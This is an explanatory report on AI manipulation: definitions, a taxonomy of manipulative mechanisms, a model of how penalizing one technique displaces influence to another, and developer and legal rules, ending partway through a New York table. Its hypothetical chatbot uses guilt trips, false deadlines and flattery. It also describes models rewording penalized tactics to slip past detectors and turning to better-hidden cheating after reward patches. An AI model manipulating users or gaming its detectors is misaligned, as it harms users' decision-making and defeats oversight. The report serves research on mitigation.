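# Mitigating AI manipulation by targeting mechanisms rather than outcomes

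## Manipulation, its mechanisms and its outcomes

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system that works through a person's biases, or through false information, rather than through good reasons. A developer or regulator can limit outcomes, for example by forbidding a chatbot to talk anyone into self-harm or a ruinous investment. They can also limit mechanisms, for example by forbidding guilt trips and invented deadlines, whatever they lead to. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argued for adding limits on mechanisms to the limits on outcomes that AI companies already had. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, where a team later based its manipulation tests on the same definitions.

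Suppose a woman tells a shop's chatbot that a blood test found her low in vitamin D, and asks whether she should buy the shop's supplement. In one version, the chatbot explains that a daily tablet is a common way to raise a low level, gives the dose on the label, suggests she check with her doctor, and mentions that a nearby pharmacy sells a similar product. She thinks it over and buys a bottle. In another version, the chatbot tells her that people who ignore a result like hers end up with broken hips, asks who will look after her children then, and falsely claims that the price doubles at midnight. She buys the same bottle at the same price, and her vitamin D recovers just as well over the winter.

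These conversations differ only in how the chatbot led her to buy, so someone who looks only at the purchase or her next blood test can't tell them apart.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users do, believe or prefer by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Rational persuasion can involve emotion, since a person who weighs how a decision will feel may be reasoning well. But the listener must be able to use the reasons, so on this view an argument in a language or jargon the listener cannot follow is disguised manipulation.

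Their definition of manipulative output has three parts:

1. The output reaches users in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, or by misrepresenting information. (Heuristics are mental shortcuts; biases are the predictable errors that come from relying on them.)
3. It does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

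The midnight deadline meets all three conditions: it is false, it plays on the fear of missing out, and it cuts short the time she has to think. The dose on the label meets only the first. Without the third condition, nearly all speech would count as manipulation, because almost any message relies on some heuristic, if only by putting one fact before another. But that condition concerns what happens in the reader's head, which nobody can determine from the text alone.

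Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. Much manipulation involves no deception. The question about the children, for example, contains no false statement but still exploits guilt. Coercion is not a form of persuasion. It openly uses incentives that people cannot reasonably resist, such as a threat to their bodily safety. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues considered coercion by AI largely hypothetical and did not cover its physical forms, but their list of manipulative strategies includes milder threats, such as a chatbot threatening to end the conversation unless the user complies.

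### Process harm and outcome harm

Process harm is the wrong that manipulation does to a person's reasoning, whatever the consequences. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action, such as lost money or an injury. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold that manipulation always does process harm, but does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or action goes against the person's own interests.

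The two kinds of harm can therefore occur separately. Rational persuasion often causes neither, as when a chatbot tells a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster than the car, and the traveller takes the train. But sound reasons can also lead to harm, even though nobody's judgement has been tampered with. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who accepts good arguments for giving a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They also imagine an AI system that argues soundly for a healthier diet to a person who goes on to develop an eating disorder.

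The vitamin buyer was manipulated but did not suffer a bad outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives a harder example. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. This seems right on balance, but it also seems that Irving would have done better to find an honest way. Philosophers who call manipulation *pro tanto* wrong mean that it counts against an act even when something else outweighs it. The manipulation and its outcome can also both be harmful, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of an AI system that manipulates a person into believing they have no friends, after which the person self-harms.

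Some dispute that manipulation always involves process harm. The encyclopedia entry reports an argument by the philosopher Sarah Buss that manipulation presupposes its target's power of choice and leaves it intact. *Autonomy and online manipulation* similarly argues, about technology, that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. This is a good objection, but it changes what needs evidence more than it undermines the concept. If part three of the definition already requires likely damage to decision-making, then manipulation does process harm by definition, and the empirical question is whether a given guilt trip or deadline does enough damage to count.

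As a proxy for process harm, Akbulut and colleagues use *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques under stated conditions. Their proxy for outcome harm is *efficacy*, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to the model, compared with a baseline. They call this "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because a person who changed their mind may have responded to the honest parts of the conversation. Propensity is practical for developers because they can observe a model's behaviour before release, when they cannot yet observe its effects on users.

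### Six groups of mechanisms

A mechanism is the psychological process by which a message changes a belief or an action, such as fear, guilt, trust, or anchoring on the first number mentioned. A technique is an observable way of speaking or designing an interface that uses a mechanism. The distinction matters because rules and tests can cover only what people can observe. El-Sayed and colleagues sort the mechanisms of AI persuasion into six groups and list under each the "model features" that contribute to it, many of which are techniques in this sense. The right-hand column below gives examples of their groups from the vitamin sale.

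| Group | Some of the features listed | In the vitamin sale |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, mirroring, flattery, sycophancy | The chatbot praises her unusual knowledge of nutrition |
| Anthropomorphism | Human name, "I" and "me", simulated feelings | It claims to have worried about her since they last spoke |
| Personalisation | Adapting to a user's views, mood or personality | It recalls that she is anxious and opens with the dangers |
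| Deception and lack of transparency | False identity, fake expertise | It poses as a pharmacist |
| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, gaslighting, social pressure, threats | It asks who will look after her children |
| Alteration of choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, decoys, selective facts | It shows a very expensive bottle first, so that the next looks cheap |

In the table, sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy or users' interests to agree with or flatter them. Gaslighting means trying to make someone doubt their own sense of reality.

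Gaslighting has no honest use, but some of the other groups do. Personalisation, for example, can serve good arguments as readily as bad ones. A chatbot that gives a person with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work has personalised its message without manipulating them. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore rank personalisation lowest for risk. They worry about it in combination with other mechanisms, as when it is used to target a fear appeal at someone prone to fear.

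They compiled the list from a literature review and from workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics, and kept the mechanisms that existing research clearly links to persuasion. Much of that research concerns people influencing people, or robots with faces and hands, so it is partly an assumption that the findings apply to text from a language model. They call the list a starting point, because there are too many possible mechanisms, and too little research on them, for a complete list. For example, false urgency, a common sales trick, has no entry of its own, so the midnight deadline in the vitamin sale would have to be classed as deception or fearmongering.

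They also admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", because real conversations mix the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. Framing makes the distinction even harder to draw. A surgeon has to present the odds somehow, and patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90 per cent survival rate than the same operation with a 10 per cent fatality rate. Some defenders of nudges (small changes to how a choice appears, meant to steer people without removing options) conclude that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative, since some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this argument by analogy with a crowded subway car, where bumping into people is inevitable but a passenger still may not use the crush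 to shove a rival for a job out of the door. That seems right, but it gives no test for telling manipulative framing from innocent framing. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as distinct from manipulation, yet the 2024 list includes defaults and anchoring, which are both standard nudging tools. Whether a default is manipulative depends on what it hides and from whom.

### Must manipulation be hidden, or intended?

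*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. An influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was influencing them. The reasoning is that people who notice an influence can allow for it, as they do with advertisements or pressure from relatives. Open guilt trips seem to be an exception, but Susser and colleagues suspect that these are usually failed attempts at hidden ones.

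The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, is not convinced that manipulation must be hidden. He borrows the case of a father who openly pressures his daughter by repeating that her parents will be sick with fear if she takes her trip to New York, until she cancels it out of guilt. In another borrowed case, someone competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her and offers her drinks, making no secret of the aim, until she relapses. Klenk concedes that covertness helps separate manipulation from coercion, which is usually open. He proposes instead that manipulators use whatever method produces the effect they want and are careless about whether it shows the target any real reasons. *Rethinking Manipulation* later renames this carelessness "indifference", because "careless" suggested a lazy person rather than a schemer.

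Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery or as pressure short of coercion, but *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) observes that each fits only some of the clear cases. The philosopher Robert Noggle tries to unify them by treating both as ways of getting people to make mistakes. According to the encyclopedia entry, he holds that trickery induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a misplaced fear, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Whether nagging and emotional blackmail work that way remains open.

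Intention is the harder requirement to apply to software. The entry describes an algorithm that tries out variations of an app's content and notifications and keeps whichever ones raise use. This is a simple form of engagement optimisation, the training or tuning of a product to increase use, retention or user approval. The algorithm could settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although no one did. One reply is that manipulation needs no intent. Another attributes it to designers who took too little care to prevent it. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the "intentionally and covertly" definition but leave both words out of their own, which depends on what an output is likely to do. That is sensible for language models, because nobody can reliably read their intentions. Akbulut and colleagues reintroduce intent with the word "deliberately", but their propensity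 measure counts manipulative cues without having to establish intent.

Whether manipulation has to be covert still matters in practice, because it affects how much disclosure can help. If Susser and colleagues are right, telling people how a chatbot is trying to influence them removes much of what makes the influence manipulative. On Klenk's view, a guilt trip can remain manipulative even when people have been told about it repeatedly.

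### Five points of intervention

There are five places where someone can act on the method of influence.

- **Written rule:** a developer forbids named techniques in its model specification, the published document on how its models should behave, or a legislature forbids them by law, which gives engineers and auditors a standard to work to.
- **Training:** the developer applies a reward penalty, a deduction from the score that training pushes the model to maximise, whenever a detector finds a forbidden technique, so that the model learns to produce it less often.
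- **Evaluation:** testers put the model through set conversations and count the techniques, often with an LLM judge (a language model that labels or scores another model's output), so that the developer can correct or hold back a model that uses them too much.
- **Disclosure:** a notice informs users that the speaker is an AI, that it intends to persuade them, or who pays for it, so that they can discount what it says.
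- **Friction:** the interface interrupts or delays, with a break reminder or a cooling-off period before a purchase, so that fear or urgency can fade before the person acts.

Disclosure and friction can work without a list of manipulative techniques, but someone has to identify a technique before it can be banned, penalized or counted. If the shop's developer trains its chatbot to stop using the midnight deadline but still rewards sales, the chatbot may sell through flattery instead, or through plain facts about dose and price. This shift from a suppressed technique to another is displacement. It is harmful when the new technique is also manipulative and benign when it is rational persuasion.

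## The argument for acting on mechanisms, and the theory of displacement

AI companies already had rules about outcomes when El-Sayed and colleagues proposed adding rules about mechanisms, so the case for the addition has to show that outcome rules leave something undone. Laid out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Manipulation wrongs people, whatever follows from it.
2. Developers can observe how a model behaves before they release it, but they cannot observe what will happen to its users.
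3. A manipulative habit can cost each person very little and still do a great deal of damage in sum.
4. So developers should restrict manipulative techniques directly, on top of restricting harmful outcomes.

The conclusion follows only if a developer who suppresses the techniques on a list reduces manipulation overall, rather than just changing its form. This premise usually goes unstated.

### Testing the premises

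Most people agree that manipulation is wrong in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues consider this agreement a practical advantage of targeting mechanisms, because outcomes are often harder to agree on. An AI system that persuades its users to count calories may help one of them reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. A rule about the outcome has to account for who the user is, whereas a rule against shaming people about their bodies doesn't. But people who condemn manipulation still disagree about what it includes. El-Sayed and colleagues list anchoring among the features that contribute to harmful persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) sorted 42 persuasion strategies into aligned and misaligned, and classed anchoring as aligned.

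The premise also doesn't settle how much a given manipulation matters. If using a fake deadline is only a minor wrong, a developer might reasonably spend the effort elsewhere. El-Sayed and colleagues add that manipulation makes bad outcomes more likely because it leaves people less able to make a well-informed choice. That is plausible, but they support it with an argument rather than data, and the example of the vitamin buyer shows that it need not hold in every case.

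The claim about observation is largely right. Even after release, a model's effects on users are hard to separate from everything else in their lives. Someone who loses money after talking to a chatbot might have lost it anyway. But some outcomes can be observed before release, by having volunteers talk to a model in a study. El-Sayed and colleagues were themselves preparing tests in which a model would try to persuade crowdworkers to do harmless things, such as downloading a fake virus.

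Short studies miss the effects of months of use, and these are also hard to detect by observing a system's behaviour. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a recommender system can't addict anyone in a single step, but could shift a person gradually if its training rewards engagement over many steps. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, raise a similar concern about systems that change what people do much later by changing what they want now. Influence of this kind can build up without any single message containing a technique that a tester would flag.

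*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives an example of a small harm, in which people stay on a platform when they don't want to and lose the chance to do the laundry. That matters little on any one evening, but the same habit can take up years. Harms also add up across people. Suppose a companion app's guilt trips keep ten million users talking for two unwanted minutes a day. No user could show serious damage, yet together they lose about 38 years every day. A rule against guilt trips would apply to this app, but one that requires significant harm to an identifiable person never would.

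But some users will be glad they stayed, so the sum should include only the minutes that users didn't want. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* recommends that the law count harm to people's time and autonomy, which would cover such cases, but someone would still have to separate the wanted minutes from the unwanted ones.

### The 2024 ranking and proposals

Developers can't act on every mechanism at once, so El-Sayed and colleagues ranked their six groups by how likely each is to damage someone's decision-making, whatever the context. They put deception and lack of transparency at the top, together with manipulative strategies such as gaslighting. Anthropomorphism, trust and rapport, and alteration of the choice environment are in the middle, and personalisation is at the bottom. They think deception always damages decision-making, while rapport can make people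 more receptive to good arguments as well as bad ones.

They call the ordering "not an exact science" and invite others to contest it. It leaves out how often models use each mechanism and how easily a detector can find it. Flattery ranks below outright lying, but flattery from a chatbot that millions of people consult every day might do more total damage than an occasional lie.

El-Sayed and colleagues proposed mitigations for most stages of a model's development and use. Testers could measure persuasive ability with games such as OpenAI's *Make Me Say*, in which one AI system tries to get another to say a codeword without arousing suspicion. They could also try to provoke gaslighting or fearmongering. Developers could instruct a model in its prompt to avoid named techniques, which is easy, but El-Sayed and colleagues saw no principled reason to expect it to work robustly. Developers could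 also build classifiers that flag manipulative text, either by giving a language model definitions of the techniques or by training it on labelled examples. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had already built some for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. A classifier could then filter a model's output or supply a reward penalty in training. More speculatively, researchers might learn to recognise manipulation from a model's internal computations.

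El-Sayed and colleagues tested none of these mitigations, but they named two ways training could backfire. Human raters may enjoy flattery and score it highly, so training on their ratings would teach the behaviour it was meant to remove. Training a model to avoid a behaviour may also make it easier to prompt the model into that behaviour, a conjecture called the "Waluigi effect". They considered it unclear to what extent this effect exists.

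### Objections to lists of techniques

Any list of techniques will miss some. An early draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, proposed to ban manipulation through "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, wanted it also to cover changes to people's preferences and the exploitation of ordinary psychological differences. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* cites a meta-analysis that found the effect of subliminal stimuli to be small and statistically insignificant. The draft therefore named a technique that may barely work and left out others that do work. Legislators later widened the wording, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists harmful manipulation and deception first among the practices the Act prohibits.

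Lengthening the list only postpones the problem. Franklin and colleagues (2023) considered listing the psychological traits that an AI system could exploit, such as suggestibility, but concluded that the list "would quickly be outdated" because researchers have yet to discover many of these traits. A partial list can still help if it covers the techniques that models use most, and a general clause against manipulation can cover the rest. But a general clause doesn't give testers specific techniques to check for, which was the appeal of targeting techniques. And a partial list helps only if models don't replace the listed techniques with unlisted ones.

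Context also causes problems, because the same words can be fair in one setting and manipulative in another. "Who will look after your children?" is a reasonable question from a life-insurance adviser but a manipulative one from a vitamin shop. A midnight deadline is useful information if the price really will go up. Rules can partly deal with this by specifying the condition, for example by forbidding only false deadlines, but the detector then needs access to the shop's prices as well as the chatbot's words. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by having models argue historical criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case had a fixed set of evidence against which a judge model could check the claims, but few real conversations come with one.

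Carroll and colleagues examined four features that definitions of manipulation draw on and found problems with each, which suggests that a developer would have difficulty replacing the list with a test for manipulation itself.

- A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing the training setup as a causal diagram and checking whether a path from the system's actions to its reward runs through a person's beliefs or moods. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and a language model can pick up manipulation without one, by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.
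- *Intent* would separate systematic manipulation from flukes. A system has it, roughly, if one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure this, least of all in language models, whose representation of the world is only implicit.
- *Covertness* depends on what people fail to notice. If researchers ask them whether a system changed their behaviour, the question may itself push them towards saying yes.
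- To establish *harm*, someone has to estimate what a person would have wanted or believed without the system, and then decide which differences are bad. In realistic cases this is a political question. Nor can one treat all influence as harmful, since a system that orders maths exercises to help students learn exists to influence them.

None of the four gives a developer a test to run on a transcript. This is perhaps the best argument for using a list of techniques as a crude substitute for a definition that nobody can yet apply.

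Crude lists also catch honest emotional appeals. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic portrayals of smoking's dangers, which may tell smokers nothing new but don't seem clearly manipulative. A detector for "stimulation of negative emotions" would probably flag a chatbot that describes emphysema to a smoker, and a model that can't say anything frightening will be bad at warning people. El-Sayed and colleagues partly answer this by defining fearmongering as exaggerating or fabricating dangers. Under that definition, a detector should compare the message with the real danger rather than flag it for its tone. That requires medical facts, and developers would still need to count how many fair warnings their detectors block.

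True but selective statements are harder to deal with. As Carroll and colleagues observe, someone who wants to stop you from flying can tell you about real, recent plane crashes. Every sentence would pass a fact-check. El-Sayed and colleagues list this technique as cherry-picking, but to detect it, a detector has to know what the speaker left out, which the transcript doesn't show. If training punishes a model for lying but still rewards it for persuading people, selective truth is an obvious strategy for it to learn.

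### Displacement as a problem of multiple tasks

The standard account of why suppressing one behaviour encourages another comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, so opponents feared that teachers would drill those skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

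In their model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), and the school can measure only basic skills, with some error. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the school. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task's own marginal cost rises. The denominator reduces the bonus to account for the teacher's risk aversion, r, and the noise in the test, σ₁².

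The important term is C₁₂. When the tasks compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, because some of the effort it encourages is taken from the unmeasured task. If an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other, the school should pay a flat salary. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

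Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the incentives for competing tasks. Displacement occurs when a developer penalizes one manipulation tactic and so accidentally encourages another. For example, a penalty on fake deadlines makes flattery more attractive by comparison.

### A worked example

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. A system chooses how much to use a named technique, x₁, and an unnamed one, x₂, so as to maximise

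x₁ + x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂²) − γ·x₁·x₂ − p·x₁

Training rewards influence, which is x₁ + x₂. The squared terms reduce the reward by more with each further use of a technique, because a message has limited space and listeners tire of repetition. The parameter γ sets how strongly the techniques compete for that space, much as C₁₂ does in the teacher example. The penalty p applies only to the named technique.

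At the maximum, a little more of either technique gains nothing, so that

1 − x₁ − γx₂ − p = 0 and 1 − x₂ − γx₁ = 0

The second equation gives x₂ = 1 − γx₁. The penalty p affects x₂ only by lowering x₁, and x₂ rises by γ for every unit x₁ falls. Solving both equations gives x₁ = (1 − γ − p)/(1 − γ²), as long as the penalty is too small to eliminate x₁. The table shows what happens when the developer raises p from 0 to 0.3.

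| γ | Named technique, x₁ | Unnamed technique, x₂ | Influence, x₁ + x₂ | Influence left if x₁ disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 → 0.27 (−60%) | 0.67 → 0.87 (+30%) | 1.33 → 1.13 (−15%) | 75% |
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 → 0.70 (−30%) | 1.00 → 1.00 (no change) | 2.00 → 1.70 (−15%) | 50% |
| −0.5 (complements) | 2.00 → 1.60 (−20%) | 2.00 → 1.80 (−10%) | 4.00 → 3.40 (−15%) | 25% |

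With γ = 0.5, a developer who counts only the named technique sees a 60 per cent improvement, but influence has fallen by 15 per cent. Influence also falls by 15 per cent in the other rows, which is a quirk of this formula, but the rows differ in how misleading the count is and how much a complete ban could achieve. If the techniques are substitutes, even a penalty that eliminates x₁ leaves the system with three-quarters of its original influence.

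Displacement isn't inevitable, as the row for complements shows. If a model uses personalisation mainly to aim fear appeals at anxious people, penalising fear appeals may also reduce personalisation, because identifying anxious people becomes less useful.

Whether displacement is harmful depends on what x₂ is. If x₂ is plain fact, displacement is benign and manipulation has fallen by the full 60 per cent, but if it is flattery, displacement is harmful and manipulation has fallen by only 15 per cent. The penalty even increases total harm if a unit of x₂ does more than twice the harm of a unit of x₁, because half a unit of x₂ replaces each unit of x₁ that disappears. This might happen when a developer swaps crude fake deadlines for selective truths that customers can't spot.

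The shift can also be abrupt. At γ = 1 the techniques are perfect substitutes. Without a penalty, any mix that adds up to 1 does equally well, but even the smallest penalty on x₁ moves the system entirely to x₂, with no loss of influence. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a similar general result for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to maximise a reward. When several behaviours earn nearly the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can make the best behaviour jump from one to another. Xu interprets earlier experiments this way, including some in which models that cheated under a simple reward moved to better-hidden cheating after researchers patched it. Adding a reward for randomness makes the shift smoother but somewhat reduces performance, and the system still shifts to flattery.

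An alternative to penalising techniques is to weaken the incentive to influence people at all. Carroll and colleagues suggest restricting what a system can do to people, or changing what training maximises. In the example with γ = 0.5, cutting the reward for influence by 15 per cent lowers both techniques from 0.67 to 0.57. Total influence falls to 1.13, the same as under the penalty, but none of it shifts to the unnamed technique. If x₂ is honest persuasion, the penalty is clearly better, since it removes far more of the manipulation without reducing good advice. If x₂ is another form of manipulation, the weaker incentive reduces total manipulation by the same amount and leaves more of what remains where testers can see it. The incentive can also be removed entirely, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat salary, though a shop that built its chatbot to sell vitamins may not want to do that.

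### What an experiment has to measure

Counting how often a chatbot uses a penalized technique can't show whether the penalty reduced manipulation overall, because the count falls by the same amount whether the chatbot switches to flattery or to facts about dosage. To test the penalty, researchers need to train one model with it and another identically without it, then measure how often each uses the penalized technique, other manipulative techniques and rational persuasion, and how each affects people's beliefs or actions.

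| Result | Named technique | Other manipulation | Rational persuasion | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Falls | Does not rise | Does not rise | Falls |
| Benign displacement | Falls | Does not rise | Rises | May hold up |
| Harmful displacement | Falls | Rises | May go either way | May hold up |

A model that gives good reasons instead of guilt-tripping people may persuade them just as well as before, so its continued influence is not evidence that the mitigation failed. A developer who took that influence as a sign of hidden manipulation would end up penalizing the model for giving good advice.

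The "other manipulation" column is the hardest to fill in because it includes techniques that nobody has listed. An LLM judge that works from the list used in training misses the same techniques as the penalty, so someone has to read the conversations without a fixed list, and preferably without knowing which model produced them. Wei and colleagues, whose training experiments are one place to look for displacement, say their taxonomy isn't exhaustive.

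A model may also learn to reword the named technique so that the detector misses it, for example by replacing "the price doubles at midnight" with "these have been going fast tonight". The count then falls although the behaviour hasn't changed, so people, or a detector that wasn't used in training, should do the final count.

Even careful readers of transcripts will miss some selective truths, so evidence of those has to come from the people the model persuaded. Franklin and colleagues (2023) list comprehension and accurate information among the four parts of an informed decision, and researchers can test both with a questionnaire. For example, the answers may show that a customer who bought the vitamins doesn't know the pharmacy next door also sells them, even if the chatbot never lied.

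## Written rules in developers' specifications and laws

A written rule against manipulation can name a technique, such as inventing a deadline. It can state a principle that people have to interpret, for example that a chatbot should never influence anyone in a way it would have to hide. Or it can forbid influence only when serious harm follows. Suppose a vitamin shop's chatbot invents a deadline to make a sale. A ban on false deadlines clearly covers this. A ban on hidden influence probably does too, though someone has to work out what the chatbot was hiding. A rule that applies only to serious harm does not, because the customer got a decent product at the usual price.

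### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with "red-line principles" for every use of its models, one of which bars people from using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation of others. OpenAI also forbids the model itself to steer users towards an agenda of its own, for example by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts, or stressing some viewpoints while leaving out others. Under a separate clause on sycophancy, the model should help users rather than flatter them or always agree, and its account of the facts shouldn't change with the way someone words a question.

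It is easy to check whether a model changes its facts to suit the user's views. A tester can ask about a vaccine once as a believer and once as a sceptic, then compare the facts in the two answers. Selective emphasis is much harder to check.

The ban on an agenda also has a gap, because the vitamin chatbot's agenda is the shop's, not the model's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record the addition of a "No other objectives" clause in September 2025, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the clause as serving the user's benefit, not revenue. The clause should stop a model from pushing subscriptions on its own initiative, but it does less when a shop has asked for sales, because following a business's instructions is part of the model's job. OpenAI's default rule against misleading users still counts against the false deadline, but the question about the customer's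 children contains nothing false.

Whether a clause can be overridden matters as much as its wording. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes most of the Model Spec as guidelines that users and developers can override. But the section "Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025, has "root" authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. It discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers.

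Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on general principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds a rule of thumb that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

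The rules for Claude let businesses that build products on it restrict what it talks about, but don't let them use it to manipulate users against their own interests through techniques such as false urgency, exploiting emotions or threats. A shop therefore can't have Claude invent a midnight deadline. Claude also should not flatter people or try to increase their use of it or reliance on it. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because the friendship is good for them and not because they feel compelled.

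One advantage of the disclosure test over a list is that it covers techniques nobody has thought of yet. Someone who cites only plane crashes to keep you from flying would find it awkward to admit, "I left out the safe flights because I wanted you to stay at home."

Open pressure can pass the same test. The father in Klenk's example, who guilt-trips his daughter out of her trip to New York, hides nothing and would happily explain what he was doing, so Anthropic needs its separate ban on exploiting weaknesses to cover his case. The test also depends on what a model would be comfortable with, which a tester can't observe. The tester can ask, but the answer is more text from the same model, and a model rewarded in training for making sales may describe its methods without any sign of discomfort.

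### Rules that require serious harm

Google DeepMind's best-known text on manipulation, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels". These are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation that September. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

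This threshold concerns what a model can do, not how it should behave. A chatbot that clumsily guilt-trips every customer would stay below it, while a model that had never manipulated anyone could cross it if it were persuasive enough for someone else to misuse. The framework classes manipulation as misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so it isn't aimed at a companion app that habitually keeps people talking. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the level "exploratory" and measures propensity and efficacy separately, though only efficacy bears directly on whether a model has reached the level.

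Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app also tend to target outcomes. They rule out false statements that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances, which again does not address the question about the children.

The European Union's AI Act requires both a technique and a harm. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, forbids companies to sell or use an AI system when all of these hold:

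1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the ban. The vitamin chatbot meets the first two conditions and perhaps the third, but buying a bottle of vitamin D isn't significant harm. The AI system that argues soundly for a healthy diet, to someone who then develops an eating disorder, doesn't meet the first condition. The ban therefore applies only where process harm and outcome harm occur together.

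Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a system can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to manipulate, although "purposefully" seems to require intent, which would be hard to show for a language model. The system might, for example, have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or learned to win over the people who rated its answers. The Commission also separates manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as long as its aims are open, its information is accurate and people remain free to decide.

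Without the harm condition, the ban could cover a great deal of ordinary advertising, and the Act's preamble states that common and lawful commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. But the condition makes it hard to apply the ban to small, widespread harms. The preamble accepts that harm can build up over time, and Article 5 mentions harm to groups as well as individuals. A regulator could therefore try adding up the unwanted time that all of a companion app's users spend on it, though it isn't clear that a court would accept this approach.

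European law already had a rule that fits the vitamin shop better. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices blacklists sales tactics that are unfair in all circumstances, with no need to prove that anyone suffered. One entry bans falsely claiming that an offer will last a very short time in order to rush the customer. Another bans telling customers that the seller's job is at risk unless they buy. A court can decide the first by looking at the shop's prices and the second by reading the conversation. These entries work well because they describe narrow acts, but that also means a seller can get around them by finding another way to rush or shame people.

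### New York's list for minors

New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader list into law on 28 October 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) adds Article 48 to the state's business law from 1 January 2027. It forbids companies to offer twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to anyone under 18, and for most of them the ban applies whether or not any harm follows. The table sorts the features that concern ways of influencing people into the six groups of El-Sayed and colleagues.

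| Group | What New York bars for minors |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flattery or sycophancy; implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure |
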